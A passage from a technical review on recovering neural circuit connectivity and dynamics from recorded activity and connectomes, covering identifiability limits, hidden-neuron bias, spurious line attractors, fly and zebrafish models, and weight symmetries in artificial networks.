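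The same number of weights stays free when the model includes the time course of the activity. A standard linear model is

τ dx/dt = −x + Wx + ξ(t),

where τ is the time constant with which an isolated neuron's activity decays and ξ(t) is white noise, which has no memory from one moment to the next. Bhandari (2026), in *Measuring the Arrow of Time*, derives every version of this model that fits a given S when the noise is known. For n neurons, the compatible set has n(n − 1)/2 dimensions. The free part is a circulation. If we plot the network's state as a point, the point can drift round the cloud of typical states in either direction, at any speed, without changing the cloud's shape. Playing a recording backwards reverses the circulation and leaves every same-time covariance as it was.

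Lagged data remove this freedom. Let C(Δ) be the matrix of covariances between each neuron's activity at one moment and every neuron's activity a time Δ earlier. Then C(Δ)S⁻¹ holds the regression coefficients for predicting the network's next state from its present one. In the linear model these coefficients equal the matrix exponential of −(I − W)Δ/τ, so taking a matrix logarithm gives

W = I + (τ/Δ) log[C(Δ)S⁻¹].

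The formula requires knowing τ, but it works even if the noise differs between neurons. *Reconstructing Links in Directed Networks from Noisy Dynamics* (2016) derives a similar formula and explains why the lag matters only for directed networks. If every connection is equally strong in both directions, the same-time covariances are enough to infer the connections.

Bhandari's proof requires sampling fast enough that no oscillation in the network completes half a cycle between samples. Otherwise, an oscillation can look the same as one that completes an extra full cycle between samples, just as a wheel on film can appear to turn backwards. Collecting more data at the same sampling rate cannot distinguish the two.

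Estimating the lagged covariance also requires following the same system through time. In gene network studies, researchers may have samples from two times without knowing which earlier sample goes with which later one. *WENDY* (2024) shows that separate covariance matrices for the two times do not resolve the ambiguity, since there is one solution for every orthogonal matrix.

Neural recordings do follow the same cells over time. *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements* (2022) applies the logarithm formula to cultured cortical neurons, recorded at eight ages on a chip with 4,095 electrodes. The method treats each electrode as one network node, so it maps influence between electrodes, which may not match the synapses.

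When only same-time covariances are available, researchers can add the assumption that the network has few connections. *Sparse dynamic network reconstruction through L1-regularization of a Lyapunov equation* (2024) searches the whole compatible set for such a network. According to Bernstein Center Freiburg's *Reconstructing networks from …* (2013), Volker Pernice and Stefan Rotter could recover the direction of connections by looking for the minimal wiring diagram consistent with the correlations between spike trains. In the two-neuron example, assuming sparsity selects the true network because it is the only compatible one with a single connection. But the direction then comes from that assumption, and the method would give the wrong diagram for a real circuit with many connections.

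Assumptions built into a fitting method can be harder to notice. *Symmetry-Induced Non-Identifiability in Neural Circuit Inference* describes a network-based method whose inferred weights stayed nearly the same when the researchers removed the spikes from its input at test time. Positional encoding, which tells the model where each neuron sits in the graph, was enough to recover a stable pattern of connections. So the stability of an estimate is weak evidence that the recording determined it.

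### When spike correlations have a unique solution

Real neurons communicate by spikes, and their synapses have delays and time courses of their own. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, extended the linear analysis to a broad class of large spiking networks in a steady state without strong collective rhythms. They work with correlations at each frequency ω:

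C(ω) = [I − V(ω)]⁻¹ Λ(ω) [I − V(ω)]⁻†,

where † denotes the conjugate transpose (the counterpart of ᵀ for complex numbers). The matrix V(ω) contains the effective connections. Each is the synapse's weight multiplied by its time course and by the receiving neuron's responsiveness at that frequency. Λ(ω) describes the fluctuations that arise within each neuron.

At any single frequency, this equation has the same ambiguity as before. But Wakhloo and Mizera prove that C, known at all frequencies, uniquely determines V and Λ if three conditions hold. Synapses must be causal, with no instantaneous effect. The network must be stable, so that a bounded input produces a bounded response. And each neuron's source of fluctuations must be private, which makes Λ diagonal, with entries that stay within fixed positive bounds. Wakhloo and Mizera set self-connections to zero by convention, because a self-connection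 has the same effect on C as a change in the neuron's own fluctuations.

Their proof starts with two networks that meet the conditions and have the same correlations. The two can differ only by a matrix U(ω) that satisfies U†U = I, a version of Q for each frequency. Because both networks are causal and stable, U and its inverse act only forwards in time. But the inverse of U is U†, which is U with time reversed, so U must also act only backwards. U can therefore act only at zero lag, which means it is the same at every frequency. No synapse transmits anything at zero lag, so U cannot mix one neuron with another. The convention about self-connections removes the remaining freedom, so the two networks are identical.

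The result identifies V rather than the synaptic weights. A strong synapse onto an unresponsive neuron can produce the same effective connection as a weak synapse onto a responsive one. As with Hodgkin and Huxley's conductances, the data determine only a product, here of the synapse's strength and the receiving neuron's responsiveness.

### Activity with too few patterns

The private noise in these models helps inference because it pushes the network in every direction. If activity stays within a few patterns, S has no inverse and the regression that gives W has many solutions. If some patterns occur but are weak, the failure is practical rather than structural, because a pattern with a hundredth of the variance needs about a hundred times as much data for the same precision.

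Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, worked out exactly which weights remain undetermined when an experimenter knows a network's steady response to a limited set of stimuli. Their model neurons are threshold-linear, meaning that each outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a steady state, a neuron's response depends only on the activity of its inputs and on its incoming weights, so the problem can be solved separately for each neuron.

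If a neuron has N incoming synapses and its responses to P linearly independent input patterns are known, each pattern that makes it respond fixes one weighted sum of its incoming weights. Each pattern that leaves it silent shows only that the corresponding sum is zero or negative. The weights can also vary freely along the other N − P directions in weight space without changing any of these responses. A neuron with 1,000 synapses and 50 known responses has at least 950 such free directions, and repeating the same 50 stimuli would not remove any of them.

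Biswas and Fitzgerald illustrate this with a neuron that has two inputs. The neuron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and is silent when the first is 1 and the second is −1. The first response requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the second requires w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0. If the neuron were fully linear, w₁ − w₂ would have to be zero, so both weights would be one half. With the threshold, w₂ can be any value from one half upwards, with w₁ = 1 − w₂.

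The activity does not determine the value of either weight, but in every solution the second synapse exists and is excitatory. Biswas and Fitzgerald call such a synapse "certain". The first synapse may be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. If the experimenter also knows that a biological limit on synaptic strength keeps w₁² + w₂² below 1, the first synapse must be excitatory too.

Measurement noise can abruptly enlarge the set of solutions. If a weak response is within the allowed error of zero, the neuron may have been silent, and a direction that the response would have fixed becomes free on one side. Biswas and Fitzgerald assume access to all the relevant neurons, so the free directions they describe are separate from any that missing cells would cause.

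### Connections inferred from a mismatched model

Everything so far assumes that the model describes the neurons correctly. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete (2020) found that when the model differs from the process that generated the data, inference in networks with strong correlations typically overestimates connectivity and finds connections where there are none, according to their summary in the Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*. This happens even when the experimenter records the whole system. *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution*, another summary from the lab, adds that the bias persists however much data there is.

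A mismatch between the model and the real circuit can create a false connection. Suppose neuron 1 drives neurons 2 and 3, which are not connected to each other. Neuron 1's activity x₁ is Gaussian with a variance of 1. Neurons 2 and 3 each have the activity x₁ + ½(x₁² − 1), plus private noise with a variance of ½. A linear model correctly finds a weight of 1 from neuron 1 to each of them. Subtracting its predictions removes x₁ from their activity but leaves the curved term, which they share. The remaining activity of the two neurons has a correlation of 0.5, however long the recording, and a linear method would treat this as a connection between them.

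Recording more neurons or recording for more hours under the same conditions would not correct such an error. Das and Fiete found that changing the experiment could reduce it. They propose giving the network a simple suppressive input that pushes it far from its usual state, then sampling the activity shortly afterwards. The summaries do not include the size of the improvement. The method is easier than most perturbation experiments because it does not require stimulating chosen neurons one by one.

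### The effect of unrecorded neurons

Most experiments record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. The connections that researchers infer between recorded neurons are therefore effective connections, which can also reflect signals that travel through unrecorded neurons. In *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017) derived an approximate formula in which the effective connection from one recorded neuron to another is the true connection plus a contribution from every path between them that passes only through unrecorded neurons.

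In their smallest example, neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and also excites a hidden neuron 3, which inhibits neuron 2. If Jᵢⱼ is the connection from neuron j to neuron i and γ is the hidden neuron's gain (how strongly its firing rate responds to input), the effective connection at each frequency is

J₂₁ + J₂₃ γ J₃₁ / (1 − γ J₃₃).

The self-connection J₃₃ represents the period after a spike when neuron 3 is less likely to fire again. The direct excitation arrives before the inhibition, so neuron 1 appears to excite neuron 2 briefly and then inhibit it, although no synapse in the circuit does both.

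Different hidden circuits can produce the same effective connection. For example, with a gain of 1, suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 directly (J₂₁ = 1) and also excites hidden neuron 3 (J₃₁ = 1), which inhibits both neuron 2 (J₂₃ = −1.5) and itself (J₃₃ = −0.5). Summed over time, the hidden path contributes −1.5/1.5 = −1, which cancels the direct connection exactly. A second circuit replaces the self-connection with another hidden neuron, which neuron 1 excites with a weight of 1 and which inhibits neuron 3 with a weight of −⅓. Its hidden paths also contribute a total of −1. Brinkman and colleagues built a similar pair of circuits whose effective connections also nearly matched over their whole time course. They note that enough data might reveal the slight differences, but that the amount needed may be impractically large.

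In large random networks, the distortion depends on how synaptic strength scales with the number of neurons, N. If strengths fall in proportion to 1/N, hidden neurons cause little distortion. If they fall only in proportion to 1/√N, as experiments in cultured tissue suggest, effective connections can differ from the true ones by about half the typical strength of a true connection. The leading term of the error is then proportional to √(1 − f), where f is the fraction of neurons recorded. Recording 50 per cent of the neurons instead of 1 per cent would reduce this term by only 29 per cent, and reducing it by two thirds would require recording about 90 per cent. Recording more neurons doesn't reduce it if the circuit is proportionally larger.

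Hidden neurons also undermine the assumption that connections are sparse. Brinkman and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 neurons in which only 20 per cent of pairs were connected, and found effective connections even between neurons with no direct connection. The effective connection between two such neurons is zero only if no path through hidden neurons links them or if the paths' contributions cancel, and in a large random network some path almost always exists.

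One remedy is to record a different subset of neurons in each session and combine the data. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2013), in *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem*, proposed this to deal with unrecorded neurons that drive two recorded ones. Each neuron goes unrecorded in some sessions, but every pair can be recorded together in at least one. If a circuit has 100 neurons and each session records a random 33, it takes about 75 sessions for the expected number of pairs never recorded together to fall below one.

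*Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) tests a version of this approach that pools lagged and same-time covariances from sessions covering about a third of the neurons. The estimates consistently beat chance in small simulated networks but got worse in larger ones, where the pooled covariance matrix may not have a reliable inverse. An estimator that ignored the neurons' nonlinearity did better than one that used its exact form, because the approximation also made the estimates less sensitive to noise. A wrong model can therefore give better estimates when data are limited, although Das and Fiete's result concerns errors that remain with unlimited data. The method also assumes that the weights stay the same across sessions.

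Wakhloo and Mizera take a different route, using the speed of direct connections. At high frequencies each synapse passes on only a small part of a signal, so paths with two or more synapses fade faster than direct ones. For neurons i and j, the correlation is then approximately

Cᵢⱼ ≈ VᵢⱼCⱼⱼ + CᵢᵢVⱼᵢ*,

where * denotes the complex conjugate. This contains only the two connections between the pair and each neuron's correlation with itself, so an experimenter can estimate the connections without recording the rest of the network.

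Wakhloo and Mizera simulated 1,000 spiking neurons, with about 10 per cent of pairs connected, and inferred connection strengths from 5.6 hours of activity in 200 of them. The correlation between true and inferred strength was 0.86 for excitatory synapses and 0.99 for inhibitory ones, which were four times as strong on average. The simulated network was of the kind that the theory describes, and they have yet to publish a test on real recordings. Using only some frequencies also means that a unique solution is no longer guaranteed, so the fit relies partly on assumed shapes for the synapses' time courses. The method needs precise spike times, which rules out most calcium imaging, an optical technique that blurs fast changes in activity.

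### A feedforward chain that looks like a line attractor

Researchers who cannot recover a circuit's exact weights might still hope to recover its dynamics, such as whether it has a line attractor. In 2024, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested whether this is possible in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using teacher and student networks. The teachers were two simulated circuits of 500 neurons that both keep a running total of an input signal.

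The first circuit is an approximate line attractor, in which one pattern of activity excites itself almost strongly enough to cancel its own decay. A pattern that excites itself with strength λ, an eigenvalue of the weight matrix, decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), which becomes very long as λ approaches 1. The second circuit is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern excites the next and none excites itself, so all its eigenvalues are zero. It holds a signal only while the signal travels along the chain, which lasts up to about τ times the number of stages.

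Qian and colleagues recorded 25 neurons (5 per cent) from each circuit and fitted a linear student with five internal variables to each recording. Both students reproduced the recorded activity very well. Qian and colleagues classified the dynamics with a score that Nair and colleagues introduced in 2023 in work on a proposed line attractor in the hypothalamus. The score is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants in the fitted model, and a value above 1 counts as an approximate line attractor. Both students scored above 6, meaning that the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next. Classifying the circuit as an approximate line attractor was right for the first circuit but wrong for the chain, whose true time constants are all equal and give a score of 0.

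A student with few variables cannot contain a long chain. It can produce slow activity only with an eigenvalue close to 1, so it fits the data with a line attractor. Modellers often make this worse by choosing the smallest number of variables that captures most of the variance. Qian and colleagues report that this rule would select at most two variables for these two circuits.

To see where the error comes from, they analysed linear networks driven by white noise, with a student that has one unit for each recorded neuron. Let W be the teacher's weights, S the covariance matrix of all its neurons, and P a matrix that picks out the recorded ones. After an unlimited recording, the student's weights are

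Ŵ = PWSPᵀ(PSPᵀ + ρI)⁻¹,

where ρ is a small penalty on large weights. The first part, PWSPᵀ, is the covariance between the total input that each recorded neuron receives from the circuit and the activity of the recorded neurons. Multiplying by the inverse turns it into a regression of that input on the recorded activity. If every neuron is recorded and ρ approaches zero, Ŵ equals W. Otherwise, the student assigns the hidden neurons' input to whichever recorded neurons best predict it.

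The smallest case has two neurons. Neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with weight w, both receive white noise of equal strength, and the experimenter records only neuron 2. If we scale the noise so that neuron 1 has a variance of 1, the covariance between the neurons is w/2 and the variance of neuron 2 is 1 + w²/2. The input to neuron 2 from the circuit is w times the activity of neuron 1. With no penalty, regressing it on the activity of neuron 2 gives a self-excitation of

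w · (w/2) / (1 + w²/2) = w² / (2 + w²).

The true self-excitation is zero. With w = 4, the fitted value is 16/18, or about 0.89, and the fitted time constant, τ/(1 − 16/18), is nine times the true one. Input from neuron 1 outlasts the noise that caused it, so it keeps neuron 2 active for longer. A model without neuron 1 can fit this longer activity only by making neuron 2 excite itself.

In this case, checking neuron 2's correlation with its own past at longer delays would expose the mistake. The fitted model matches how quickly this correlation starts to fall, but after three time constants the true correlation is 0.18 and the model's is 0.72. A modeller who saw this could add a hidden neuron, which would give the model the right dynamics. The sign of the connection would still be unknown, because the statistics of neuron 2's activity depend on w only through w². A hidden neuron that inhibits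 neuron 2 with a weight of −4 produces exactly the same statistics.

Longer chains make the error larger even when each weight is modest. With w = 1 and one hidden neuron, the fitted time constant is 1.5 times the true one. If neuron 2 is the last of 100 neurons in a chain, each driving the next with a weight of 1, the factor is about 11. Qian and colleagues prove that as the chain grows while the number of recorded neurons at its end stays fixed, the student's largest eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach zero. The student becomes a line attractor because, in the student, the recorded neuron next to the hidden part of the chain excites itself with a weight close to 1.

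This error does not occur when the teacher's weights are symmetric. The teacher's activity is then a sum of patterns that decay independently, each at its own rate. A recorded neuron's activity is a mixture of these decays, and a mixture cannot decay more slowly than its slowest part. Qian and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, none of the student's eigenvalues exceeds the teacher's largest. For example, if two neurons excite each other with a weight of 0.9 and the experimenter records only one, the fitted self-excitation is 0.81. That implies a time constant of 5.3τ, while the slowest true one is 10τ, so the student underestimates the teacher's memory. In a chain, by contrast, each pattern feeds the next, so activity can last much longer than any one pattern would alone.

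They also show that a student recovers a symmetric line attractor even from a small fraction of the neurons, as long as the attractor is nearly perfect and its activity is spread across the circuit. Fitted models therefore tend to detect real line attractors of this type, but they also produce attractors that the circuit lacks, so finding one in a fitted model is weak evidence that the circuit has one. Real circuits are also unlikely to qualify for the exemption for symmetric weights. If each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, as modellers usually assume, an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron cannot have equal weights in both directions unless both weights are zero.

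Qian and colleagues also found this problem in low-rank networks, a popular model of the cortex in which the weights confine most activity to a few patterns. With 5 per cent of the neurons recorded, a student fitted to a rank-2 teacher with no slow dynamics had an approximate line attractor, and one fitted to a rank-3 teacher had a plane of slow states. With nonlinear neurons, some students had stable states or repeating cycles that the teacher did not have. Four fitting methods all produced attractors that did not match the teacher's, and giving the students extra units to stand in for the unrecorded neurons did not remove the effect.

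The conditions in these tests were favourable, since the student's units had the same dynamics as the teacher's and the input was either known or white noise. In an animal, a slowly changing input from another brain area could also make a circuit look as if it had a long memory of its own. Measuring the wiring could rule out some of the alternatives, and Qian and colleagues regard directly perturbing the activity as the obvious way to confirm an attractor. They leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the stimulation to tell a line attractor from a feedforward chain.

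## What a complete wiring diagram adds

A recording from the end of a feedforward chain can look like one from a line attractor, but a map of the connections would distinguish the two. If each neuron in the chain excites only the next, activity can never return to the neuron where it began, however strong the synapses are. The map helps less when the circuit contains a loop. Two neurons that excite each other can hold their activity for a long or a short time, depending on the strength of their synapses, and the map is the same in both cases.

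In this section, "mechanism" means a circuit's dynamics.

To make a connectome, researchers image brain tissue with an electron microscope, trace each neuron through the images and count the synapses between each pair. They have now done this for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that the result fixes which neurons connect to which and with how many synapses. It does not fix how excitable each type of cell is, how strong each synaptic contact is or how fast the cells respond. It also leaves out the effects of neuromodulators. Researchers usually need other evidence, such as which neurotransmitter the sending cell makes, to tell whether a connection excites or inhibits.

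One common way to turn a connectome into a model is to write the weight of each connection as

w = α σ N,

where N is the number of synapses, σ is +1 or −1 for the sign, and α is the unknown strength of a single synapse. Even with N and σ known, the modeller still needs α, as well as a threshold and a time constant for each neuron. A connectome is therefore the nearest biological equivalent of an artificial network's weights, but a much less complete one.

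The synapse counts also contain errors. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* cites evidence that two reconstructions of the fly's compass circuit, which stores the direction the animal is facing, can differ about as much as the circuits of two different flies do. Even small errors can matter, since in pilot simulations for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), changing the connection weights by 1 per cent in the most damaging direction raised the median error in the stored heading from 3 to 21 degrees.

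### Known wiring and unknown neurons

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used teacher and student networks to test how much the missing properties matter. The student had the teacher's wiring but not its single-neuron parameters, such as gains and thresholds. They adjusted the student's parameters until it reproduced the activity of a few recorded teacher neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons in the two networks. Two of the teachers had wiring based on real connectomes, those of the circuits that control movement in fly larvae and of the adult fly's compass circuit.

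In Beiran's talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, training the student only to perform the teacher's task was often not enough, because networks with the same wiring and task could still have different dynamics. Recording a small subset of neurons removed this ambiguity, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar could infer the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. Without the connectome, this failed. The minimum number of recorded neurons depended on the dimension of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network.

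A linear example shows why the dimension matters. Let xᵢ be the voltage of neuron i and gⱼ the unknown gain of neuron j, and suppose that

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ gⱼ xⱼ.

Suppose also that the known wiring has the form Wᵢⱼ = aᵢcⱼ + bᵢdⱼ. Every neuron then receives a mixture of the same two signals, Σⱼ cⱼgⱼxⱼ and Σⱼ dⱼgⱼxⱼ. Once any starting transient has died away, each voltage is

xᵢ = aᵢp + bᵢq,

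where p and q are smoothed versions of the two signals. The connectome supplies a and b for every neuron, so recording two neurons gives two equations for p and q at each moment. For example, if neuron 1 has a = 1 and b = 0, and neuron 2 has a = 1 and b = 1, then p is x₁ and q is x₂ − x₁. A third neuron with a = 2 and b = −1 must have a voltage of 3x₁ − x₂, although nobody has recorded it. Two recorded neurons are enough whether the network has a thousand neurons or a million, and activity with ten independent patterns would need ten.

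Without the connectome, a and b would be unknown for the third neuron, and its voltage could be any mixture of p and q. Similarly, if a network's output on a task depends only on p, the network can perform perfectly with many different time courses of q.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also estimates which neurons an experimenter should record first to improve predictions of the rest. In the linear example, the best pair is two neurons that mix the two signals very differently. If neuron 2 had b = 0.01 instead of 1, q would be 100(x₂ − x₁), which would multiply any noise in the recordings by 100. Because a and b come from the wiring, the experimenter can find a good pair before recording anything.

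The gains remain almost entirely unknown. In the example, they affect the activity only through four sums, such as Σⱼ cⱼgⱼaⱼ. With 1,000 neurons, the gains can therefore change in 996 directions without altering any voltage. Recording all 1,000 voltages would not help while the activity stays within the same two patterns. Nonlinear neurons would add some constraints, but the example shows that it is possible to predict every neuron's activity without knowing every neuron's parameters.

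### Predicting responses in the fly's visual system

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test on a real connectome, models the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. It uses no recordings to set the model's parameters. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 identical columns that each receive light from one point in the visual field.

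A network of this size with unconstrained wiring would have about 2.2 billion parameters. Treating the columns as identical reduces the number to about 3 million. Adding the connectome and assuming that a connection's strength is proportional to its synapse count reduces it to 734. The 734 parameters are a time constant and a resting voltage for each of 65 units (one cell type counts as two) and a synapse strength for each of 604 connections between types.

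Lappalainen and colleagues trained these 734 numbers on short clips from an animated film. A separate decoding network estimated how each part of the image was moving at each moment. It received only the model's current activity, so it could not detect motion by comparing frames itself. The researchers trained 50 such models and compared the models' responses with 26 published experimental studies.

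Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light turning on or off. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the model with the lowest task error got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and their main input cells are not tuned to motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues removed the models' ingredients one at a time to see which ones the predictions depended on. Models with the full connectome and random parameters still predicted the on or off preference well, but not the direction of motion that T4 and T5 cells prefer. The on or off preference probably depends mostly on how many inhibitory connections a signal passes through on its way from the eye, since each one reverses the signal's sign. Consistent with this, the models predicted this preference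 accurately only when they used the measured signs of the connections.

Even after training, models that specified only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells do, predicted activity poorly. Adding the cell-to-cell connections was enough to predict how strongly T4 and T5 cells favour one direction of motion, but predicting which direction also required the synapse counts.

Even with the full connectome and training, the 50 models did not agree on a single mechanism. Their T4c cells, which prefer upward motion in the real fly, fell into three groups:

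| Behaviour of T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The errors of the first two groups differed by less than 0.4 per cent. In the downward group, two of the cells that inhibit T4c, called Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their on and off preferences. Keeping only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion also selected the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar describe this effect, in which measuring one cell type determines the behaviour of others.

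Later tests of the released models suggest that the ambiguity is widespread. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 models and found that 190 of the 400 were within 45 degrees of the fly's. Random directions would give about 100. In the ten models with the lowest released task errors, 51 of 80 were within that range. Lappalainen and colleagues had also found that models with lower task error had more realistic tuning, and they based their main comparisons on the ten best. Their successful predictions therefore describe the better models as a group, and any one trained model may be wrong about a particular cell.

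The models also differed in which cells they relied on. Dhawan silenced the output of all T4 and T5 cells and tested whether each model could still estimate the motion in eight clips. Forty models succeeded on at most two clips, but two models still succeeded on six. The silencing also removed eight of the decoder's 34 input types, so the test does not show exactly where each model computes motion.

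A connectome may constrain activity more when the wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave each student network the connections and signs of a teacher network, but not the connection strengths, and trained it on the same task. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the responses of matching neurons in student and teacher had a median correlation of 0.85. When 80 per cent existed, the median was 0.38. Adding estimates of connection strength with errors of up to 50 per cent raised the correlation above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. The fly model lies between knowing no strengths and having an estimate of each one, since synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but not the strength of a single synapse.

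### Recovering signs and strengths in a simulated zebrafish

Researchers who can record activity as well as map the wiring may not need to measure the signs of the connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* tests this in a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving patterns. The circuit has 36 units. Eight early units receive visual signals and drive 24 late units, which drive four command units that control swimming and turning.

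In two separate searches, a language model repeatedly rewrote the code of candidate models to make them better at predicting the circuit's activity. The first search used no information about the wiring. For the second, the researchers provided a table showing which early units connect to which late units, but not the signs or strengths of those connections. They also specified the order of the three groups, where the visual inputs arrive, and that the late units do not connect to one another. They trained the candidate models on three kinds of visual motion and kept a fourth for testing.

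They then measured each model's effective connectivity, which is how much a small change in one unit alters the next value of another. The best model found with wiring information recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition from early to late units, including relative strengths. The best model found without it largely missed these connections and made the late units drive one another instead.

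This mistake is easy to make because the late units' activity at any moment is a fixed function of the early units' activity. Both groups therefore carry much of the same information, and a model can predict the late units' next values from either. The wiring information ruled out the wrong choice because it showed that the late units have no connections among themselves. The signs and strengths of the real connections still had to be inferred from the recorded activity.

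| Median of the 50 best-scoring models | Without wiring information | With wiring information |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar motion | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Prediction error, new motion | 0.0083 | 0.0003 |
| Error in effective connectivity | 7.58 | 0.34 |

Both groups of models were almost perfect on familiar motion, on a scale where activity runs from 0 to 1. They differed greatly only on the new motion and in effective connectivity. Comparing only the top-scoring model from each search would exaggerate the benefit of wiring information for new motion, making it roughly 500-fold instead of 28-fold, because the top model without that information generalised much worse than most of its group.

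The test does not isolate the value of the connection table, because the second search was also given the other facts about the circuit's organisation. The conditions were also much better than in a real experiment, with every unit recorded, the sensory input known and very little noise. Still, these conditions help to explain why the fly models needed measured signs and the zebrafish models did not. The fly models learned only from a task, which many patterns of internal activity can solve, while the zebrafish models had to match the activity of every unit.

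### Predicting activity without recovering parameters

The zebrafish model recovered the influence of one unit on another, but not the circuit's synaptic weights. It matches part of the circuit's dynamics with a different set of parameters. For each connection from an early to a late unit, the model's code contains 32 input weights where the simulated fish has one, so no single number in the model can be compared with the simulated fish's synaptic weight.

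The form of the fly model's equations is fixed, but the task cannot determine all 734 of its parameters. For any cell type that does not receive light directly, doubling the resting voltage and the strength of all inputs from other types doubles the cell type's voltage. Halving the strength of its outputs to other types then leaves their input unchanged, because a synapse's output in this model is proportional to the voltage above a threshold of zero. If the decoder reads this cell type, halving the matching decoder weights keeps the task error the same too. These parameters are therefore structurally non-identifiable even with a complete connectome. Measuring the cell's voltage in millivolts would remove the ambiguity, but measuring only the shape of its response would not. Lappalainen and colleagues treat the model's voltage units as arbitrary for this reason, and rescale the responses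 before averaging across models.

Even nearly correct parameters can give bad predictions. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) studies teacher networks whose activity becomes chaotic when the connections are strong enough. In a chaotic network, small differences grow exponentially. If they double every 50 milliseconds, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the activity in about a second. A student network with almost exactly the right weights would therefore predict the detailed activity only briefly, though it might reproduce the overall statistics.

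### When unknown parameters decide whether the wiring matters

Researchers often argue that a circuit's wiring matters for its function by showing that a model with the real wiring outperforms models with shuffled wiring. Liu tested whether such conclusions depend on the parameters that a connectome leaves out. One test used a connectome-based model of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate odours with reward or punishment. Liu tried 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured parameters.

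Liu first compared real and shuffled wiring for the connections from Kenyon cells, which respond to odours, to the neurons that read out their activity. When Liu chose parameters that made the real wiring work, it did better than the shuffled wiring by 0.09 on a measure of how accurately the model remembered 60 odours. Those parameters could have favoured the real wiring, so Liu also chose the best parameters for each version separately, and the real wiring still did better by 0.09. But when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with imaging data, the real wiring did worse by 0.09.

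The result depended almost entirely on the share of active Kenyon cells that belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests this share is about 44 per cent, and at that value the model with the real wiring could not learn the task at all. Since real flies do learn, Liu attributes the failure to a fault in the model rather than in the fly's wiring. Choosing parameters to make the model work would have hidden that fault.

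Another of Liu's conclusions did not depend on the unknown parameters in this way. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment on separate pathways improved learning under all three methods of choosing parameters, and mixing them was not better under any of the 200 parameter combinations. A modeller can therefore defend this claim about the model without knowing which combination is closest to the fly's.

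The compass simulations show that task performance alone is a poor test of such claims, because networks can learn the same task with different dynamics. After training, shuffled networks, in which 70 per cent of the connections had been moved, stored a heading over 40 time steps as well as networks with the real wiring did. But all four successfully trained networks with the real wiring had a ring of activity states, in which neighbouring states corresponded to neighbouring headings, and none of the 12 shuffled networks did.

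## Recovering a network's weights from its inputs and outputs

The 50 models of the fly's visual system shared a wiring diagram and a task but differed internally. A task only requires good answers on a limited set of inputs. Knowing a network's exact output for every possible input would provide much more information, because those outputs define the whole function the network computes. Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have asked whether this function determines an artificial network's weights. For many kinds of network it does, apart from a few changes to the weights that leave the function the same.

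In this section, "mechanism" means the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its summed input.

### Three changes that leave the function the same

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

f(x) = 3 tanh(2x + 1) + 5 tanh(x − 4),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Listing the second unit first reorders the parameters but does not change f.

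Flipping the signs of a unit's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves f unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The first unit could have an incoming weight of −2, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of −3, and it would still contribute 2.28 to the output at x = 0. A layer of 10 different tanh units has 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion settings of the weights and biases give the same function.

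Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Such a unit allows a continuous change, because a positive factor can move from its outgoing weights to its incoming weights and bias. For example,

3 max(0, 2x + 1) = 1.5 max(0, 4x + 2),

and both sides equal 9 at x = 1. The function determines the point where the unit switches on (x = −½) and the product of the incoming and outgoing weights (6), but not the two weights separately. Walch and Eisenberg's analysis of voltage-clamp data likewise found that the data determined only a product.

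Moving along this curve of equivalent settings can distort measures of how sensitive a network is to its weights. Like the Fisher matrix, these measures depend partly on the choice of units. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) cites a 2017 result that rescaling a trained network this way can make the curvature of its error arbitrarily large without changing the function.

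All three symmetries are cases of structural non-identifiability, but they are mild because each hidden unit still responds to the same property of the input. Reordering only renames the hidden units, flipping a sign negates a unit's activation, and rescaling changes the activation's scale.

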